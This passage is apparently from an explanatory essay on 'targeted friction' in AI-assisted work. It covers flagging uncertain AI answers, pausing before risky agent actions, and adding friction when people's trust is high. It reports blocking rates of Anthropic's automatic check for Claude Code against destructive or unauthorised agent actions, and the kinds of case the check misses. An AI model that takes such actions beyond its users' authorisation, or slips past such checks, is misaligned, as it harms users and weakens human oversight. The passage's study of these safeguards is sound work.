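When a missed error costs $15, limiting the step to the uncertain sentences nearly doubles the gain. At $40, adding the step to every sentence is better, because catching errors in the other sentences is then worth the time. The switch comes at about $20, so targeting suits work in which mistakes are only moderately costly.

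Like a targeted bonus, targeted friction depends on the AI being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence had been unrelated to its errors, the 280 flagged sentences would have contained only about 34 errors, and at $15 the targeted step would have gained about $20. Targeted friction also does nothing about the AI's confident mistakes, which *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns about, and it could make them harder to catch. If people took the absence of a flag as a sign that the answer was right, and their correction rate for the 125 errors among the unflagged sentences fell by ten percentage points, they would miss about 12 more, which would cancel half of the gain from the flagged sentences.

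People also need to be able to outperform the AI on questions that are hard for it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. But when people saw the AI's two most likely answers, they became more accurate only on the questions the AI had got right. Flagging uncertain answers can direct people to likely errors, but they may still accept the wrong answer.

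Employers can also add friction where mistakes would do the most harm, which doesn't require the AI to judge its own accuracy. Deleting a customer database deserves a pause even if the agent is sure, while a change that someone can undo in a second may not. The automatic check that Anthropic now uses by default in many Claude Code sessions works partly this way. It lets most actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user.

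In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers rejected 143, only six of which the check had missed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943. The check does less well on subtler cases. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it missed 17%, and Anthropic warned that it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. In Yan's study, a different automated reviewer blocked only about 54% of the unwanted actions, no better than people who approved each action themselves.

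A third option is to add friction when people seem to trust the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, both with a simulated AI. After each question or case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

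In one experiment on the science questions, people whose trust was above eight had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice before giving a final answer. They accepted less wrong advice and were more accurate than people with similar trust who didn't have to wait. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't compare this with a pause on every question, but they did make that comparison for explanations of why the AI might be wrong. The explanations helped more when people saw them only at moments of high trust. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse when they saw the explanations every time than when they saw none.

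It is hard to know how much someone trusts the AI at a given moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from people's past behavior, but none of their methods was accurate enough. Asking people to rate their trust after every answer would work, but it would itself add friction to every case, which is what measuring trust was meant to avoid.
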